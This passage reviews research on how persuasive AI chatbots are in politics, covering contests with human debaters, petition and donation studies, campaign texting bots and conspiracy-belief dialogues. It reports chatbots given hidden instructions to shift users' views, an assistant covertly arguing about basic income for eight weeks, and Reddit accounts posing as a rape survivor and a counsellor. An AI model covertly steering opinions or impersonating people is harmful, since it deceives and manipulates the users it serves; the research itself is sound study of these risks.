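| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £10 per conversation | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

Persuaders earned more per conversation the more effective they were relative to the AI. The selected laypeople came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue best.

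The AI's 4.6 percentage point lead over the debaters is based on its average across three experiments. In the experiment the debaters took part in, the AI led by 6.0 points.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. The AI's lead shrank by more than that, from 6.0 to 4.1 pp, so some of the narrowing probably came from other differences between the two experiments.

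None of the 275 laypeople and debaters clearly beat the AI. The best of them, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, four points below the AI's. Individual results are noisy, with only about 20 conversations per debater, and the statistical method pulls them towards the group's average. But even without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates (each coached debater has two) were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16.

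### Slowing the AI down

Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test whether these differences in length and speed explained the result, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words per reply.

Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct the overall average. For example, if the first half of the conversations averaged 60 words per message, the next target would be 42. The final average was 55 words.

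This restricted AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the ordinary one and tied with the coached debaters (a gap of 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The ordinary AI's lead over them therefore depended on how much it could write in the time available.

The researchers think the extra text persuades people because it contains more facts, which fits the earlier finding on information density. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, about twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them or how enjoyable it was. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

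The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. Coaching led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Either the debaters chose better claims, or something else in their messages compensated for making fewer. The restriction also changed both the length and the speed of the AI's replies, so it is unclear whether long replies that arrive slowly would keep the AI's advantage. Long, instant replies may leave the reader less time to think of objections.

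The contest's rules also limited the humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers would be faster.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who considers it good news for human reasonableness if facts are what persuade people. This is less reassuring because participants in the contest seemed to have trouble telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a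 lot.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, by 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4).

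About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, compared with more than a third after one month in the team's earlier experiments. The researchers had published plans in advance for the experiments themselves, but not for this follow-up. Still, a difference that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Nobody in the contest had regular conversations with the same persuader, so it did not test whether repetition would sustain the effect.

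### Chatbots against campaign videos

Most voters never have a long talk with a canvasser, but they do see adverts. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, which had 12,988 participants and ran in August 2025, they also compared the chatbots with a campaign-style video. The figures given earlier for the immigrant tuition policy, 20.3 pp for the chatbots and 13.5 pp for the video, come from that experiment. Chatbots arguing against raising the minimum wage to $15 moved a net 13.6% of people out of the camp that supported the rise, but the video on that issue failed to load. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, in which a similar advert had an effect of 9.7 pp. Reweighting that result to match the new participants reduced it to 5.9 pp. Only the tuition result is therefore a randomised comparison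 between chatbots and video.

The tuition video lasted 43 seconds. Conversations with the chatbots could last up to 500 seconds. A typical one had seven turns, in which the participant wrote about 70 words and the chatbot about 600, which alone take two or three minutes to read. The chatbots' effect was about 1.5 times as large as the video's, but they took several times as long to achieve it, so the video was more persuasive per minute.

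Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on how much of a voter's time a campaign can get. If a voter will chat for five minutes, the chatbot will probably do more than one short advert, although five minutes of different adverts might work just as well. If the voter will give only 40 seconds, the chatbot won't have time to present its arguments. The comparison with the debaters is fairer in this respect, because the humans and the AI had the same kind of conversation.

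The effects also differed across the seven models. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error are wide, so only the gap between Claude and Grok is reasonably secure.

All four models seemed better at arguing for liberal positions than for conservative ones. Claude's effect was 26.2 percentage points in the liberal direction and 11.8 in the conservative one. But the chatbots always argued against the participant's initial view, so the liberal and conservative arguments went to different people. On the minimum wage, all four models did better arguing for the increase when measured by the number of supporters, but better arguing against it when measured on the full five-point scale. The two measures can differ because a supporter who goes from "strongly agree" to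 "agree" has moved a point but still counts as a supporter.

### When asking for facts backfires

Chen and colleagues gave half the chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and the other half the information prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. On average, the information prompt made no difference, but its effect varied widely between models. The table shows the effects in the November experiment.

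| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The drop for GPT is the most convincing of these differences because GPT-4.1 also showed a drop in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The gains for Claude and Grok were smaller, and were under one point in August.

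To look for an explanation, the researchers had another model rate the conversations from 1 to 5 on ten persuasion strategies. With the information prompt, GPT-5 scored much higher on citing named sources and figures (4.8 instead of 1.8) and lower on asking about the user's situation (2.8 instead of 4.0). It also expressed more doubt and less often urged the user to act. The prompt may have replaced a style that already worked with one closer to a briefing paper.

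Across all conversations, citing sources and figures had no detectable association with opinion change. Urging action had the strongest positive association, and rebutting the user had the strongest negative one. These are correlations, and users' reactions could have influenced the chatbot's tactics. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest writing to a representative once the user has started to agree, and to rebut a user who keeps disagreeing.

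This complicates the case that facts persuade but doesn't overturn it. The ratings measured how heavily a conversation relied on named sources and statistics, while the count from the contest included all checkable claims. A model can cite the Congressional Budget Office four times and still make fewer checkable claims than a model that cites no sources.

### Signing and giving

All of these experiments measured opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign a petition. In the study, 14,779 British adults each talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or pig welfare. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. Participants counted as having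 signed only if they then entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

Compared with a neutral conversation, the chatbots raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8p per person. In another task, participants could click a button up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation. The chatbots added 2.3 clicks, but this effect depended on a single petition about child poverty.

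The second experiment compared eight strategies. Letting the chatbot choose freely among the other seven worked best, adding 23.7 percentage points. Having people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6 points. Giving them facts about the issue added the least, 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes.

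More generally, a chatbot's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate link. But other evidence also suggests that the two effects are not closely linked. The more participants felt they had learned from a chatbot, the more it changed attitudes (a correlation of 0.87), while its effect on signing showed no such pattern (−0.15).

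The likely reason is that attitudes and actions changed in different people. For example, two people might talk to the chatbot about protecting trees. One has always cared about the subject but has never come across the petition. The chatbot can hardly make her more favourable, but it prompts her to sign. The other has never thought about trees. The facts he learns make him slightly more favourable, but he doesn't sign. Political scientists call the first effect mobilisation and the second persuasion.

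The data fit this account. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. A check suggested that supporters' attitudes changed less not just because they were already at the top of the attitude scale.

Mobilising supporters may be more useful in an election than trying to change candidate choice, which campaigns shift very little in the final weeks. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots also increased supporters' stated likelihood of voting. But signing a form on the same screen is much easier than going to a polling station days later. Northeastern Global News' *Text messages get out the vote* (2026) describes a field experiment that enrolled about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterm elections. Its texts raised turnout by 0.25 pp, according to *Political texts can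 boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. The texts were not conversations, so a chatbot might do better, but the gap between 0.25 and 19.7 gives an idea of how much the action and the setting matter.

### The canvassers' home ground

The last experiment in the expert contest tested fundraising. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

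Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, about three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave were more generous. It was told to explain what individual donations achieve, which is information about the action itself, whereas the facts that had comparatively little effect on petition signing were about the issue. The experiment tested no other AI strategy, so it cannot show that information about the action made the difference. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion mechanisms they were asked about, including emotional ones, but this may only mean that they came away convinced.

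About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new donation. That would matter to a charity that depends on monthly donors, but may not matter to one that wants a single gift.

### Newer models, spoken conversations and unpaid voters

| Experiments | Models tested |
|---|---|
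| Expert contest, 2025–26 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Tuition and minimum wage, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3, Grok 4 |
| Petitions, 2025–26 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 |

Stronger models are now in use, and they may be more persuasive. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, chatbots running on Claude 3.5 did not significantly outperform human campaign messages, while the newer models did. But an AI that already answers in under a second would gain little from more speed, so further gains in persuasiveness would have to come from better arguments.

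The restriction to text probably favoured the AI. Debaters train to speak, and canvassers usually work face to face, which Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, consider the gold standard for lasting attitude change on polarising topics. Speech would remove much of the AI's advantage in volume. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply of 294 words would take two minutes, and a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. Since the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed, it might well lose much of it on the phone. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with persuasive AI voices, but the experiment compared male-sounding with female-sounding voices, not AI with people.

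Campaigns do, however, use text. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports on platforms whose bots imitate candidates and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. Unlike the participants in these experiments, those voters have not agreed to a conversation and are not paid to finish it. They can ignore or resent the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to see the messages and does not examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

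The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to convince. A voter may pay more attention to a short text from a friend than to 37 facts from a stranger, but none of these experiments tested this.

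## Do these effects appear in everyday use and in campaigns?

In everyday use, a chatbot can change political opinions only among people who talk to it about politics or tolerate it raising the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters by giving thousands of American voters a chatbot for everyday use and secretly having it argue with some of them.

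### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks, participants earned money by using the assistant for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

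- **Stealth (1,422 people).** The assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Overt (632 people).** These people also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

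The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money or AI. The assistant's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences about UBI only when a conversation already touched on such subjects, and at most once per conversation. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information.

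| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a three-question UBI index | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

In the same population and on the same questions, the overt effect is about ten times as large as the stealth effect, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

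### Why the stealth effect was so small

Many people in the stealth group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third had seen the assistant mention UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest, along with suggested conversation topics about money, and the share rose to 60%. If the other 40% did not change their views, the effect among the 60% was 0.034/0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD, which is less than a sixth of the overt effect. The researchers' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD. This is because they counted only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points.

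Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five or six must come from differences between the stealth and overt conversations.

People in the stealth group who encountered UBI did so in nearly four conversations on average, and the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words each time. That makes roughly 200 words over eight weeks, compared with 212 in a single overt chat, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. Someone who asks for help with a household budget, reads two sentences about UBI and goes back to the budget has little reason to think about them. The overt chatbot stayed on the subject and could answer objections.

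Timing probably matters too. The survey measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while some of the stealth mentions were weeks old. Some people's conversations had offered an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey. In this group, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers defined the group afterwards, based on how people had used the assistant, so the figure is only suggestive.

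The assistant also argued more effectively for UBI than against it. It found fewer natural openings to argue against the policy, and often conceded its benefits before expressing doubt. In the stealth conversations, opponents of UBI moved 0.057 SD towards it and supporters moved 0.022 SD away. In the overt conversations, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 and 0.22 SD). The stealth effect was therefore about a quarter of the overt effect for opponents and a twentieth for supporters, though these comparisons were not part of the original plan.

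Even with this restrained approach, the stealth group rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 SD) and as trying harder to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 SD each). They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but they were being paid for it.

### When people are already on the subject

In July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested hidden instructions on another topic by paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant was instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, without volunteering any harms. For the others, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted answers to five questions on the topic by 0.168 SD, about five times the stealth effect on UBI.

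Three weeks later, 60% of the difference remained (0.101 SD). It then fell to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

The assistant hid its aim in both tests, so hiding it doesn't by itself prevent persuasion. Steering seems to work better when the conversation is already about the topic, for instance when a parent asks whether her daughter should have an Instagram account and the reply covers only the benefits. The test is weaker evidence than the UBI experiment because the researchers did not register a plan in advance and participants were paid to raise the subject.

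Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Unlike survey participants, the users did not know they were in a study. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made the test public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results. In their draft, AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. That comparison is loose because the researchers did not randomly assign people to AI or human comments. The users had also come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, and a delta is a public gesture that may overstate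 how much someone's opinion has changed.

### How campaigns used chatbots in 2026

Some campaigns try to influence what voters' everyday AI assistants find, though they don't control the assistants themselves. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test in which chatbots answering questions about Georgia's Senate race kept citing Democrat Jon Ossoff's website because its pages on the issues were detailed and clearly labelled.

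Campaigns that started conversations with voters mostly did so by text message. Javaid reports that a person usually writes the first text and a bot takes over once the voter replies. Convos, a company that sells such bots, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 by July 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them despite being, in his words, "personally pretty against AI". Republicans adopted AI faster overall. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that their strategists were using it in April to simulate how voters would react to events, while AI agents that would phone voters and try to persuade them were still in the future.

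The clearest figures come from the April 2026 race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a Convos bot to text voters it had identified as undecided. The bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions. More than 1.1 million people received a text and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

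Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond to its texts, and that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. If so, 0.5–2% of the people it contacts get that far. The company also reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts.

Taylor won easily, but the win doesn't show whether the bot had any effect. As of early December, no campaign or vendor appears to have published a randomised test of whether its AI conversations changed any votes. The closest thing to a post-election assessment is Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, which covers AI-made adverts rather than conversations. Javaid reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use these adverts. James Talarico, one of the candidates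 whom deepfakes targeted most often, won the Senate race in Texas, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without them.

The low reply rate also makes the effect of such texts very hard to measure. Suppose the Wisconsin group had texted a random half of its 1.1 million targets, and the bot had shifted the votes of those who replied by a generous 5 percentage points. With a 0.9% reply rate, the average effect across everyone who got a text would be 0.009 × 5 ≈ 0.045 points. Even if researchers could see every ballot, the two halves would typically differ by about 0.1 points by chance, which is more than the effect itself.

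A better design would be to text everyone and randomise only those who reply. Half would talk to the persuasive bot and half to one that only explains where to vote, and a survey would then ask both groups about their choice. With 10,000 replies, and if everyone answered the survey, the groups would typically differ by about 1 percentage point by chance, so an effect of 5 points would be obvious.

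### From one conversation to an electorate

A campaign's net influence on the vote depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how persuasive it is:

**net influence = (*r* × *e* × *d* × *s*) − *o***

Here *r* is the share of voters the campaign reaches, *e* is the share of those reached who engage in a conversation, *d* is the average effect on their vote in percentage points, and *s* is the share of that effect left on election day. *o* is the amount the other side's persuasion offsets, in percentage points of the whole electorate.

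The inputs below are illustrative, with one set pessimistic and the other optimistic from the campaign's point of view. The 1% engagement rate resembles Wisconsin's, and 10% is the top of Vector Political's range for replies of any length. The 1.5 pp effect is roughly what a single chatbot achieved in the American experiment, and the 5 pp effect is roughly what one achieved in the Canadian and Polish experiments.

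| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Reached (*r*) | 20% | 60% |
| Engage (*e*) | 1% | 10% |
| Effect on those who engage (*d*) | 1.5 pp | 5 pp |
| Persists (*s*) | one third | one half |
| Influence before opposition | 0.001 pp | 0.15 pp |
| Votes gained in an electorate of 5 million | 50 | 7,500 |

The optimistic result would decide a very close race, but the pessimistic one almost never would. Most of the 150-fold difference comes from reach and engagement, which together differ by a factor of 30. If opponents run an equally good campaign, *o* cancels the gain in either case. The formula assumes that people who answer a campaign's texts are as persuadable as participants in experiments, and it leaves out turnout. If a voter replies because she already supports the candidate, the bot can't gain her support, though it might persuade her to vote.

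Someone who controls an assistant that people already use could have more influence than a texting campaign, because even a very weak effect can outweigh a strong one if it reaches enough people. In the stealth experiment, the 1 pp effect on support for monthly payments is an average over everyone assigned to the altered assistant, so it already combines *e* and *d*. If half the electorate used such an assistant, the influence before accounting for fading and opposition would be 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 pp, more than three times the optimistic figure for a texting campaign. That estimate is very uncertain, because the effect's interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 pp and the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should move easily. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

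### The cost of a persuaded voter

Engaging voters also costs money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a campaign would pay per vote. In their first survey experiment, a three-minute video and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for the immigrant tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. They then bought adverts on Meta's platforms to see how much it would cost to get people to talk to a chatbot.

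| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video as a YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advert | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid-survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The cost per vote is the cost per contact divided by the effect, for example $2.39/0.05 ≈ $48. (A summary of the 2026 journal version by Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives a range of $48 to $75.)

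Chatbots look cheaper only because of how the researchers adjusted the effects. They assumed that a real YouTube advert would achieve 1% of its effect in the survey, while a real chatbot conversation would achieve 100%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. Using the median, the advert would have an effect of 0.7 percentage points and would cost about $7 per vote, far less than any of the chatbots. The advert would be the cheapest option if it kept more than about 2% of its survey effect.

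Some difference in the adjustment is reasonable, since people who choose to chat are paying attention and people waiting for a YouTube video may not be. Newer models would also improve the chatbot's figures. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had 1.5 times the effect of a short video, which would reduce the $48 to $32 if the lasting effect grew in proportion. But newer models wouldn't make more people willing to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (again about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

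### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues think they probably do, because few people seek out political conversations with chatbots. On their platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September, which found that 0.51% were about elections or voting and 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. At 0.51%, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks.

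Estimates of political use are higher when they count people instead of conversations or define politics more broadly. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations, and that most of these questions were factual. A Pew survey found that 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, while another survey put election-related use of AI at 40%. But asking a chatbot for election information, such as when the polls close, does not necessarily involve debating politics with it.

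Survey participants may also be easier to persuade than other people. When Velez and colleagues tested overt conversations about UBI on Prolific, the effects were 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters they recruited by email.

A study of one issue over eight weeks may instead understate what lasting dependence on AI could do. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the stealth persuasion began, and people in the stealth group then encountered UBI in about two conversations on average. Someone who has relied on the same chatbot for years for advice on work, money and health might trust it far more. A company could also steer answers on many subjects at once, or train the model to persuade instead of adding an instruction.

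The experiment offers little evidence that effects build up. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend. People whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities to bring up UBI were no more persuaded, although the top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78. But a difference of about one conversation is too small to show what hundreds would do. The evidence that low engagement limits persuasion is therefore strong for campaigns, which have to attract people to each conversation, and much weaker for companies whose assistants people use every day.

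Long use may also reinforce users' existing opinions, which Velez and colleagues did not test because their assistant always argued against the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 American ChatGPT users asked the same election questions just before the midterms, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD, mainly through what they emphasised. These results are preliminary, and the audit did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

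## Can AI talk people out of false beliefs, or into them?

Whether the US government blew up the World Trade Center is a matter of fact, not opinion, yet people who believe it did have long had a reputation for not changing their minds when shown evidence. A common explanation is that conspiracy theories satisfy psychological needs, such as a need for certainty or a wish to feel unique, which gives believers a motive to ignore contrary evidence. In *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a systematic review, about half of the methods were priming tasks, such as prompting people to think analytically, and most of these had small effects at best.

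Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed the simpler explanation that earlier corrections were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may rely on different evidence. One might point to a third tower that fell on September 11 although no plane hit it, and another to unusual trades in airline shares before the attacks. A leaflet about melting steel addresses neither point, but an LLM can respond to whatever reason a person gives.

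### The debunking dialogue

The experiments had four steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they believe and the evidence that convinces them.
2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, condenses this into a short statement, which the participant rates from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who leaned towards believing it.
3. The treatment group discusses the theory with the model for three rounds, about eight minutes in all. The model has the participant's reasons and rating, and an instruction to argue them out of the belief. The control group talks to the model about something else.
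4. Everyone rates the statement again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did in the first study (13.8 to 19.7), and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). In both studies, the treatment group's belief fell by about a fifth from its initial level. In the first study, 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so most people in the treatment group still believed their theory, but less firmly. The effect was smaller (5.8 points) but still detectable among those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

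The first study's effect showed no sign of fading after ten days or two months, but conversations about British policy lost more than half of their effect within a month. One possible reason is that someone who has learned why the third tower fell can recall the explanation the next time the subject comes up, whereas a policy opinion depends on many considerations that come to mind at some times and not others.

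In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They corrected the dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September. The main sample shrank from 2,190 to 2,044 people, but the reduction in conspiracy beliefs was still about 20% and lasted two months. The more detailed figures above are from the original analysis and may have changed slightly. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

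The method also works on beliefs closely tied to prejudice or partisanship. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) and *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues), which concerns election denial, both report reductions. Velez and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from the *AI Trials Observatory*, a running review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg (2026), that AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials.

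That is much smaller than the 1.15 and 0.79 SD of the two original studies, but part of the gap may arise because the size of an SD depends on how spread out the ratings are. The researchers excluded everyone who rated their belief below 50, which narrowed the spread. If a drop of 16.8 points equals 1.15 SD, the SD was about 15 points. If the SD were 25 points, the same drop would be 0.67 SD.

### The facts or the messenger?

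An AI might have an advantage as a debunker because people see it as neutral, or because backing down in front of a machine is less embarrassing. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 participants. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. Neither the label nor instructing the model to write more like a human made a detectable difference.

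The researchers conclude that the facts are what change people's minds, and that a person who could assemble the same facts would do equally well. The null result supports only part of this, by showing that people can change their minds without thinking they are talking to an AI. If an AI gains from seeming impartial and an expert gains from seeming knowledgeable, the two advantages could cancel out. Also, only 45% of the expert group described their partner in clearly human terms, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest didn't say what they thought. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed in spite of the AI label, which would make the label a handicap.

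*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes. But it disappeared when the model had to persuade without presenting counterevidence, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026).

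A new conspiracy theory is harder to counter because there may be few facts to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Dialogues with a language model lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 and 7.5 points, respectively, compared with an unrelated conversation, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with a list of the known facts. The effects did not reliably differ between Republicans and Democrats.

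Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model spent less of the conversation on evidence and logic than in dialogues about older theories. It spent more on pointing out how little anyone knew yet, asking questions and recommending credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, but the effect on belief was about the same size. Facts matter, but a chatbot can also reduce belief somewhat by showing that a theory goes beyond the evidence.

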